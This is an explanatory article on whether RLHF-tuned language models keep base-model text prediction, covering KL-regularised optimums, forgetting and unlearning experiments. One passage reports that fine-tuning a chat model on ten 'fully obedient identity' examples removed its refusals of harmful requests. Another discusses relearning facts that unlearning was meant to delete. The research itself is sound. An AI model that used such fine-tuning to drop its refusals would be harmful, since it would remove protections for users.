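# Whether RLHF-trained language models keep or lose the ability to predict ordinary text

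## The question and the terms it needs

Developers first train a large language model, a neural network, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large collection of documents. Most people only use an assistant, which is the same network after further training on example dialogues and human judgements of its answers. The further training makes the network worse at predicting ordinary documents, such as news stories or encyclopedia articles. The earlier ability may remain in the weights, the network's learned numbers, but not be used when the assistant runs normally, or the further training may have overwritten it.

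A *base model* is a network trained only to predict the next token. *Post-training* is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The best-known part of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and an *RLHF model* is an assistant that has gone through it.

### Scoring a prediction

A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that has read "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. After "all" is added, the model computes a new distribution, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77. We can generate text by drawing a token from each distribution, appending it and repeating. We can also score the model on existing text by looking up the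 probability it gave to each token that actually came next.

The usual score is the *log-loss*, the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities over the N tokens of a text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The log-loss for the two tokens "all the" is (0.82 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.54 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the log-loss, here 1.72, which means the model's uncertainty was on average about the same as in a choice among 1.72 equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures indicate better prediction.

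Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the RLHF version of this model gives "all" a probability of 0.20 and "the" 0.60. Its log-loss is then 1.06 and its perplexity 2.89. The difference between its log-loss and the original model's, 0.52 nats, is the *prediction gap*.

*Temperature* is a dial on the distribution. The last layer of the network produces a score s(w) for each token w, and the probabilities come from exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum. A temperature T divides every score first, as in the definition in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* slides:

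$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

At T = 1 the learned distribution is unchanged. At T = 0.5 the four probabilities above become 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. Their order never changes. "All" is the most likely at every temperature, by a wider margin when T is lower and a narrower one when T is higher.

An assistant also takes its input in a particular layout. The *chat template* turns a list of messages into one string of tokens, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. A chat model still just continues a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library. But Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which come from the same base model, mark turns with different tokens, and the guide warns of drastically worse performance if they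 are given the wrong ones.

Base models need no template. In pretraining, a raw document follows a single special token, the *BOS token* (for "beginning of sequence"). Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the base version of Llama 2 as completing any text that arrives without tags. In the Llama 3 family, conversations also open with the BOS token, as Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* shows, but a role marker comes directly after it. The role marker therefore distinguishes a chat from a raw document for a Llama 3 assistant. A news story that comes straight after the BOS token is a different input from the same story pasted into a user's message, so anyone who measures a prediction gap has to choose between them.

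### From base model to RLHF model

A base model completes text, which is often unhelpful. Given a question, it may well write more questions, since many documents are lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Most methods for training assistants are still based on these steps.

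They began with supervised examples. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts with such answers. The training objective at this stage is still next-token prediction, but on different text. Developers often leave the user's side of the dialogue out of the loss, so the model is trained to predict only the answers. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a model trained this way may be unable to write a plausible user message.

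Next comes a reward signal. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a single number r such that preferred answers score higher. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference between two rewards therefore stands for the log-odds that a person prefers one answer to the other.

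The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process would drift towards odd text that happens to please the reward model, so the objective contains a penalty for moving away from the supervised model:

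$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_RL is the model in training, π_SFT is the model after the supervised step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over answers from the model in training, is the *KL divergence* between the two models, which measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty compares the model in training with the supervised model, not the base model, and only on answers to prompts, not on ordinary text such as news articles.

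Ouyang and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including question answering and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added a third term to the objective, which rewards the model for giving high probability to pretraining text. This term is the log-loss on ordinary documents with its sign reversed. Adding it reversed much of the decline in performance, and contractors liked the answers as much as before.

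More training recipes have appeared since then. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In *Fine-tuning and Alignment*, Heintz (2026) teaches supervised training on examples first, then preference training by RLHF or DPO, then targeted reinforcement learning in areas where a strong reward is available. Some of these steps probably damage text prediction more than others. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared methods across several tasks and model families and found that reinforcement learning caused substantially less forgetting than supervised training, mainly because it trains the model on its own output. If that carries over to ordinary text, the supervised step may cause much of any gap attributed to RLHF.

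### The question in *Predicting vs. Acting*

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared base models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with RLHF versions of the same models. The RLHF versions predicted text worse on every kind of corpus tested, even chat data. The team noted that this might be "merely a surface-level change", with next-token prediction "still hidden within the weights of the adapted model", and that the output layers may simply not use the information. They put a full answer "beyond the scope of this paper", but found that the RLHF models still lagged after some further training on ordinary text, so recovering the ability is at least not trivial.

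Li and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap, but it fits whether RLHF models keep or lose the ability to predict ordinary text. They found that an RLHF model, given the same prompt a hundred times, returns to the same long phrases in the same order. They interpret these phrases as scaffolding for long, coherent answers. To write such an answer, a model has to keep its own later text predictable, whereas a predictor of arbitrary documents has to preserve all the uncertainty that real documents have. They suspect that a network of fixed capacity cannot do both perfectly. They may be right, but their argument is about which outputs serve which goal. The same phrases would appear whether the network narrowed its outputs while keeping the predictor intact or overwrote the predictor to do so.

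The answer matters to anyone who wants to use an assistant to simulate human writing, which base models do well. If the assistant still has the ability, an intervention that takes little effort could turn it back into a simulator. Otherwise, one needs the base model, which developers do not always release. The answer also bears on whether people see post-training as adding a manner of speaking to an intact model of text or as rebuilding that model.

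### What "latent" can mean

An ability is *latent* if it does not appear in normal use but can be restored by an intervention too small to have taught it from scratch. This definition does not specify the kind of intervention, so people who say an ability is "still in there" may mean different things.

Saying that a model keeps the ability may mean that another prompt can bring it back. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so whatever a short prompt brings out was already in the network. When Marek and colleagues gave the small assistant Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only a BOS token, it began to write what looks like pretraining data. The first three samples opened like a report of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python script. This suggests that the ability remains, but a model can write text that looks like a web page without its probabilities being as accurate as the base model's.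 A long prompt raises a different problem, because a model can learn from examples in its context. Ten pages of an author's prose may supply the information that the test was meant to find in the network.

They may mean that a fixed rescaling of the outputs, the same for all texts, brings it back. The simplest such rescaling is a change of temperature. If RLHF had only sharpened the example distribution from 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 to 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, a temperature of 2 would restore the original exactly without adding any information about English. If RLHF had instead moved "the" above "all", no temperature would put them back in order.

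A third possibility is that a small change to the weights is enough to restore the ability, such as a brief run of training on ordinary text, perhaps through a *LoRA adapter*, a small trainable matrix added to weights that otherwise stay frozen. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call drops in performance on old material that the network still stores *spurious forgetting*. They argue that such drops often come from a loss of "task alignment", roughly the network's readiness to apply what it knows to the task at hand. This kind of evidence is hard to interpret because even brief training can teach a model something new, so a model that improves after a thousand documents may have recovered a stored ability or learned it again. A fair test would compare its improvement with that of a similar network that never had the ability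 and was trained on the same documents.

The ability counts as *erased* if restoring the accuracy takes about as much training as learning it for the first time. Some trace of the ability may survive in the weights, but it is of no use if it doesn't reduce the training needed.

A real prediction gap may fall under more than one of these headings. A change of prompt might close some of it, a little training might close more, and the rest might close only with relearning. The *recovery fraction* is the share of the gap that an intervention closes. In the invented example, the gap was 0.52 nats, so a prompt that lowered the RLHF model's log-loss from 1.06 to 0.80 would have a recovery fraction of one half.

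### Why a higher log-loss does not settle it

The RLHF model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.20, where the base model gave 0.44. One network might still compute the old 0.44 in its middle layers and then, in a last step, shift more than half of that probability to chatty openings such as "Certainly". Another might have lost the phrase and give 0.20 because "all" is a common word after "for". Both networks have a log-loss of 1.61 on that token.

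People easily mistake a rise in a model's loss on old data for the erasure of what it had stored. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as the physical overwriting of the weights that encoded an old task, which leaves the knowledge "destroyed". But the formula printed beside this definition shows only that a training step on new data makes the loss on old data much larger. The loss would also rise if the network still stored the knowledge but had stopped using it.

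Experiments show that a low test score does not always mean a model has permanently lost an ability. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on facts about invented people, then only on facts about new people. Recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and later declined for good. A single test taken while recall was falling could not have distinguished the temporary collapse from the lasting decline. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models that reason in Greek, found an apparent loss of ability across twelve experimental arms, but this result came from how the researchers elicited the answers.

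Log-loss can detect retained learning that a pass-or-fail test doesn't, which is one reason to prefer it here. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers wrote facts into a model one after another. Many of the earlier facts later failed every accuracy check, yet the sentences stating them kept a median of 69% of the log-probability they had gained when first written in. But log-loss still measures only the model's outputs, and RLHF raises it. That increase alone doesn't show whether the model has lost the ability to predict ordinary text. Finding out requires changing the prompt, the scaling or the weights and measuring how much accuracy returns, or examining the network's internals.

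## What the RLHF objective implies about recovering the base distribution

The reinforcement learning step maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from an earlier model. If training reached the exact optimum of that objective, a simple formula would describe the resulting model, and anyone who knew the reward could use it to recover the earlier model. The objective therefore does not require the network to erase anything. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, and the difference matters most for ordinary text.

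### The optimum

Take one prompt x, and let p_base be the model that the penalty refers to. Training looks for a distribution q over whole answers y that maximises

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reward r equals β log e^{r/β}, which lets us merge the two sums:

$$J(q) = -\beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

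The denominator is positive but does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), turns it into a probability distribution:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(q ‖ p\*). The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if q = p\*, so p\* is the only optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as the base model, preserved but tilted exponentially by the reward.

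*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The earlier model is the prior, e^{r/β} is the evidence, and p\* is the posterior. The paper shows that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if another answer scores almost as high. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets the formula the same way and adds that a strong penalty makes the update small.

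In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) regard this dependence on the prior as a defect. Because p_base remains a factor in the formula, its biases reach the tuned model even if the reward represents human preferences perfectly. The same dependence helps anyone who wants to recover the base distribution.

Taking logarithms gives log(p\*/p_base) = r/β − log Z. Z is the average of e^{r/β} over the base model's answers, so log Z lies between r_min/β and r_max/β, where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest possible rewards. It follows that

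$$\left|\log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)}\right| \le \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\beta}$$

With a bounded reward, every answer that the base model could give keeps a nonzero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) has a corollary to the same effect, that the optimum gives every option some probability if the reference model does. An unbounded reward can reduce probabilities to zero. Korbak and colleagues mention a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word, which amounts to a reward of minus infinity for any text that contains one. These texts all get probability zero, so we can't work out from p\* which of them were more likely under the base model.

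### A worked example and its inversion

Suppose a prompt asks for a way to sign off an email, only four answers are possible, and β is 0.5 (the numbers are invented).

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | e^{r/β} | Product | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regards | 0.50 | 1 | 7.389 | 3.695 | 0.890 |
| Best | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.072 |
| Cheers | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.036 |
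| Whatever | 0.05 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The products sum to Z = 4.151, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. The bound allows a change of up to 4 nats in either direction, or a factor of about 55. "Whatever" comes closest to this limit, falling by 3.4 nats, or a factor of about 31.

On text that follows the base distribution, the base model has a log-loss of 1.14 nats (perplexity about 3.1) and the tuned model has a log-loss of 1.67 nats (perplexity about 5.3), so the prediction gap is 0.52 nats. The tuned probabilities still reflect some of the base model's knowledge. "Best" is still twice as likely as "Cheers" because both have the same reward. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of how reasoning models follow hints, uses the special case in which a single option earns a reward R. That option gains R/β in log-odds, and the others keep their relative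 probabilities.

Changing the temperature can't undo this tilt. A temperature of 4.9 would bring the odds of "Regards" against "Best" back from about 12 to 1.7, but it would also lower the odds of "Best" against "Cheers" from 2 to about 1.15.

We can recover the base probabilities exactly by multiplying each tuned probability by e^{−r/β} and dividing by the sum of the results. The multiplication gives 0.120, 0.072, 0.036 and 0.012, which sum to 0.241, and the division returns 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The calculation needs precise inputs because it multiplies any error in the tuned probability of "Whatever" by 7.4 before rescaling. Starting from the rounded figures in the table gives 0.061 for "Whatever" instead of 0.05. This magnification grows exponentially with a wider range of rewards or a weaker penalty.

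In practice, p_base is usually the model after the supervised step, not the base model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, uses the supervised model as the reference, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A perfect inversion would therefore return the supervised model, including any damage the supervised step had done to text prediction.

The formula also applies to whole answers, whereas log-loss concerns one token at a time. Let V(s) be the average of e^{r/β} over all the ways in which the base model might complete a partial answer s. The optimal probability of the next token w is then

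$$p^*(w \mid x, s) = p_{\mathrm{base}}(w \mid x, s)\, \frac{V(s, w)}{V(s)}$$

Correcting a single token therefore requires an average over every possible continuation. Comparing two complete answers to the same prompt is easier because Z(x) cancels, leaving only their two rewards to compute. Estimating Z(x) itself takes a lot of computation, as Rafailov and colleagues note.

In the token version, the bound holds for the whole answer, however long it is, so over N tokens the average rise in log-loss is at most (r_max − r_min)/(βN). If rewards span 4 points and β is 0.1, the limit is 40 nats in total, or 0.04 nats per token for an answer of 1,000 tokens. A measured gap of several tenths of a nat per token over a text of that length would be too large for an ideal tilt with those settings, and would mean that something else had changed the model.

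### Why the outputs alone cannot reveal the base distribution

The inversion needs the reward. Suppose we have only the tuned probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to express the reward through the two distributions:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

DPO is based on this equation, which also shows that the tuned model's probabilities alone don't determine the base distribution. For any base distribution that gives every answer some probability, the equation gives a reward that makes p\* the optimum. In the email example, a base model that gave each of the four sign-offs a probability of 0.25, with rewards of 1, −0.26, −0.60 and −2.15, would end with the same tuned probabilities. So would a base model that started with those probabilities and received the same reward for every answer.

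Knowing the differences between rewards for the same prompt is enough to remove the ambiguity, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves the optimum unchanged. A developer who kept the reward model could compute these differences. DPO has no separate reward model. Its implicit reward is β times the log-ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the reference model's, so computing it requires the reference model.

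This limits what an observer can infer from the probabilities for a given prompt. The network may still contain the base distribution in its weights and produce it in another context.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The inversion works only if training reaches the optimum. Suppose training stopped when the email model had acquired only half the tilt, as if β had been 1. Inverting with β = 0.5 would then overcorrect, giving "Regards" a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.50 and "Whatever" 0.18 instead of 0.05.

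Training probably often ends somewhere other than the objective's optimum. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, on continuing film reviews with positive sentiment. A classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure the reward and the distance from the reference model. DPO obtained more reward at every distance, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. The two methods optimize the same objective, so PPO cannot have reached the optimum. Developers may also stop training early on purpose. Xiao and colleagues infer from public statements that OpenAI does this, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the KL divergence reaches a threshold.

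Training may also fail to reach the optimum. Korbak and colleagues point out that there may be no setting of a network's weights that produces p\*. Dymetman gives an example small enough to compute exactly, in which the model writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three and earns a reward if the first matches the last. He let the trained model look back only one token, so it could not represent the ideal solution, which is the base model restricted to the nine rewarded sequences. As he weakened the penalty, the model put 99.6% of its probability on a single sequence. Another model with the same one-token limit came almost twice as close to the ideal by one measure of distance. A less limited model, which could represent the ideal, also collapsed under a weak penalty because of the early steps of training.

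The KL penalty protects against this less than its name suggests, because it averages over the answers of the model in training. The prediction gap on text that follows the base distribution is also a KL divergence, but it averages over the base model's text. In the email example, the divergence in the penalty's direction is 0.35 nats and the prediction gap is 0.52, and the two can differ far more. If a model cut the probability of "Whatever" to one in a million and otherwise kept the base proportions, the divergence in the penalty's direction would be 0.05 nats and the prediction gap would be 0.49. The model would almost never write the word, so its absence would barely affect the penalty, but the model's loss on the word would be about 14 nats whenever a human signed off that way.

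*ARMOR* (2026), a paper on unstable reinforcement learning, tracked both divergences in training. With ordinary penalties, the model could collapse onto a few kinds of answer while the penalty stayed low and the divergence in the other direction became much higher. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the expected reward itself. The penalty only opposes that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully. Dymetman notes that some recent methods drop the penalty, which leaves no p\* to invert.

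An even more basic limit is that the objective covers only answers to chat prompts. It doesn't cover contexts such as the opening of a news story after a BOS token, so the formula doesn't constrain how the model continues the story. If the model were a lookup table with a separate row for each context, training on chats would leave the news rows unchanged, and the prediction gap on news would be zero. In a neural network, all contexts share the same weights, so an update that improves a chat answer also changes the predictions for news. How far RLHF moves the weights has to be measured.

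The gap on ordinary documents is therefore a side effect. It might resemble the tilt, as if each article were an answer scored by a reward model, or it might be quite different. If it is different, inverting the ideal formula would correct for a change that never happened.

### Whether acting and predicting must conflict

The conflict is clear for a single context, since no distribution can give "Regards" a probability of both 0.50 and 0.89. Li and colleagues argue that it also applies to the network as a whole, and that at a fixed capacity, better training methods can reduce the trade-off but not remove it.

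They start from the randomness of sampling. A prompt rarely determines how a document will continue, so an accurate predictor spreads its probability over many continuations. When a model writes a long answer, it samples each token from its own distribution and then conditions on that token, even if it was a mistake. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of derailing the answer (an invented figure), a 1,000-token answer would go wrong 63% of the time. They think base models are particularly exposed to this because the last few words are usually the best guide to the next word in human writing, so one incoherent token can make the rest of the text incoherent.

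They then turn to the Bellman equation, the standard equation of reinforcement learning for the value V of a state s:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \Big\}$$

Here a is an action, R is its immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and P is the probability that the action leads to the state s'. If P is the same for every action, planning is useless. An agent that can choose its next state exactly does at least as well as one in the same environment whose actions have more random outcomes. For a language model, much of the randomness comes from its own sampling, so it can score better by producing text that makes its own continuation almost certain. Li and colleagues suggest that the long phrases repeated across an RLHF model's answers are text of this kind.

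One network may be able to both predict ordinary text and write as an assistant, depending on context. A base model's probabilities already vary this way, as they are sharply concentrated after the opening of a standard software licence and spread out after the opening of a poem. An assistant's answer could be one more kind of text, identified by the markers of the chat template. The Bellman equation doesn't rule this out. It favours low uncertainty about tokens that the agent will write itself, and mispredicting the next word of somebody else's news story doesn't increase the agent's reward.

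Li and colleagues anticipate part of this reply and object that prompts almost never specify the desired behaviour fully. The objection is fair when a base model is asked in plain words to act as an assistant. It is weaker for special tokens that appear only in chats, because a network can learn to change its behaviour when those tokens are present. The tokens are a less clear signal when a user asks the assistant to continue a news story, since the chat template indicates an assistant's answer but the user wants a journalist's prose.

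Their own measurements partly support the reply. When RLHF models continued their own text, the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On human text, the RLHF models gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did. The collapse is thus largely confined to the model's own writing, which is what a switch would produce. But a complete switch would also restore the base model's accuracy on human text, and the RLHF models did not regain that accuracy.

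The remaining question is whether one network has enough capacity for both behaviours. In the ideal formula, p_base is a factor of p\*, so an ideal assistant needs the reference model's probabilities to compute its own. The two behaviours would therefore share most of what they need, and the model would also have to represent the tilt and the signal for when to apply it. *InfAlign* (2024) argues that the KL penalty in effect lets one model handle both the supervised task and the reinforcement learning task, and proves this for log-linear models, which are far simpler than neural networks. But Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple filters, no model that writes token by token can match the filtered base distribution, so some sacrifice may be unavoidable. Li and colleagues don't estimate its size, and their argument would hold whether the loss were a thousandth of a nat or half a nat.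 Experiments that deliberately limit a network's capacity can provide more evidence.

The reply shows only that a network could keep both abilities, and ordinary RLHF does not train it to do so. InstructGPT's training did, through an extra term for predicting pretraining text. That term succeeded without lowering ratings, which is hard to reconcile with a steep trade-off between the two abilities but would fit a shallow one. Li and colleagues suggest a system that calls either a separate predictor or a separate agent, depending on the task. This would avoid the conflict but require two sets of weights.

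The two explanations also have different implications for recovering the lost accuracy. If the network ran out of capacity and reused some that the predictor needed, the accuracy would be erased, and restoring it would make the assistant worse in some way. If training merely did not reward the network for predicting documents well, the accuracy could be latent or erased, depending on how much of the predictor the updates happened to overwrite.

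## Experiments in which it is known whether knowledge survived

Nobody has a list of everything a base model knew before RLHF, so nobody can check afterwards whether all of it survived. Researchers can avoid this problem by supplying the knowledge themselves. They train a network on invented facts or a simple task, train it further on something else, and then look for what they put in. None of these experiments studies RLHF. The further training is supervised training on new material or an attempt to delete facts, and most of the networks are small. The experiments are useful here because we can compare their test results with a known answer.

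### Recall that falls and returns

Zheng and colleagues, who coined the term spurious forgetting, invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a network on statements about 100,000 of them, then on questions and answers about the same 100,000. The second stage taught the network to answer questions but added no facts. They then trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

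Training for 150 steps seems unlikely to erase the facts about 100,000 people. To check, the team took copies of the network from many points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training scored 96%. One invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so these answers must have been in the weights all along. The comparison is also conservative, because the recovery test required the whole answer to be right, while the original measurement required only the first token to be right.

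Zheng and colleagues also compared the directions in which training moved the weights. The first 150 steps moved them in nearly the same space as the earlier question-answering stage had, which the team interprets as undoing that stage. Later steps moved the bottom layers in a different space. Freezing the bottom layers during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. *SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between answers in the wrong format and answers with the wrong content, in models that handle images and text.

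Zheng and colleagues also trained a chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity. The rate at which it resisted harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than the birthdays are, because refusing is a single behaviour, and ten examples might be enough to teach it to a capable model that had never refused anything.

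### Why the test facts must be independent

Retraining can also teach a network facts that it had lost, so counting the training steps helps only if we know how many to expect. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make this objection to earlier research on relearning, which had no reliable baseline. They add that some unlearning methods are designed to make fine-tuning slow, so even slow relearning would not prove that the information was gone.

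Their solution is to retrain on some of the facts and test on others. They studied *unlearning*, training meant to delete chosen facts, such as dangerous ones, from a model. After applying it to a set of facts in Llama 3 8B, they split the set at random into two parts, T and V, then retrained the model on the 628 facts in T and tested it on the 157 in V. The facts have to be independent, so that someone who knew everything in T would still have to guess at V. The year in which the World Health Organization was founded, for example, doesn't follow from the dates of other events. Retraining on T can therefore undo a general tendency to withhold these facts, but it can't teach the model what is in V.

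They measured the result by comparison with the original model, which they also retrained on T:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}}$$

When unlearning did not badly damage the rest of the model, most of the information about facts learned in pretraining remained. The recovery rate for these facts was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested.

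Because the questions were multiple choice, a recovery rate differs from the share of lost accuracy that returns. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%. If the original model scored 80% (an invented figure), a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which is 83% of the way from guessing to the original score.

Deeb and Roger also tested one set of invented facts, random birthdays that they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. With two of the unlearning methods, the recovery rate for birthdays was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is roughly what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get, so those two methods may have erased them. Deeb and Roger suspect that information added by fine-tuning is more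 superficial and easier to remove. If they are right, this is encouraging for recovering text prediction, which a network learns in pretraining.

They also ran the test on a model in which they had suppressed individual facts. They first taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some birthdays and keep others. The suppressed facts had to remain in the first half, because the second round of training didn't change those layers. Accuracy on the suppressed facts was 35% after unlearning and returned to 83% after retraining on T.

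V may survive even when training on T fails to recover it because, as Deeb and Roger note, a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network. They also warn that their approach suits facts better than skills. They could not easily split coding ability into two independent parts, and the ability to predict ordinary text would be even harder to split.

### A fresh learner as the baseline

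How quickly an ability returns can still be informative with a suitable comparison. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared a network that had once had an ability with one that had never had it.

In their main experiment, a small network learned to count how often the letter "a" occurs in a string. In one version, it had to count "b" instead in one of every thousand counting examples. The team then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings in which "b" occurred exactly once more than "a", so the network could either learn to count "b" or go on counting "a" and add one. After fine-tuning, it did well only on strings where this shortcut worked, so it was mostly using the shortcut.

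In this version the network gave wrong answers when asked to count "a", but it still computed the correct count internally. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values, could recover the number of "a"s. When the team deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, chosen because deleting them helped with the old task, the network counted "a" correctly again and became worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call the added part a *wrapper*. If f is the old function and g the wrapper, the fine-tuned network computes g(f(x)), which here is f(x) + 1. People who think RLHF adds a manner of speaking to an intact model have something like this in mind.

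The team then retrained the networks to count "a". The fresh learner, which had counted only "b" from the start, needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only with the larger of two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). Networks that had practised both letters in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000.

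The 3,000-step figure shows that slow recovery can make the damage look larger than it is. Deleting a handful of neurons restored the shortcut networks' counting, so the ability was almost intact, yet retraining them took two thirds as long as teaching a network that had never learned to count.

Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison with small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists and then retrained them to include twists again. The fresh learner was a model whose pretraining stories had contained none. Two of the six fine-tuned models started from the same share of stories with twists as the fresh learner, which makes them the easiest to compare:

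| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 3,000 steps, accuracy no longer distinguishes the models that once knew how to write twists from the one that never did, so a test of final accuracy alone would miss the early difference. The early figures are also rough. Nearly all the percentages in the full results are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from a small number of stories. The loss curves are better evidence, because the fine-tuned models' loss dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the fresh learners never reached.

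Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. This holds best for their gentler fine-tuning, which used a learning rate about a hundredth of the pretraining rate. When they used a tenth of the pretraining rate, their probe detected less of the original counting ability in networks that had learned the shortcut.

### A shared shift that hides old facts

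In all these experiments, researchers had to retrain or edit the network to recover the old knowledge. Palit and colleagues sometimes recovered old knowledge without doing either, and their experiments also show in the most detail how training can hide a fact without erasing it.

They invented people with attributes such as a hometown and an employer, and randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. The 2,000 people in set A had answers from one half, and the 2,000 in set B had answers from the other. A small transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) learned all the facts in both sets. The team then trained it on 500 new people, without showing it the old ones again. In one run, the new people (set C) had answers from both halves. In the other, the new people (set B′) had answers only from set B's half.

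Training on C made recall of both old sets decline slowly and steadily. Training on B′ hardly affected recall of B, but recall of A collapsed before the network had learned most of the new facts, partly recovered as the network learned them, and then slowly declined. At its lowest, recall of A was 12%. But when the team ranked only the answers in A's own half, the correct one still came first for 86% of the facts in A.

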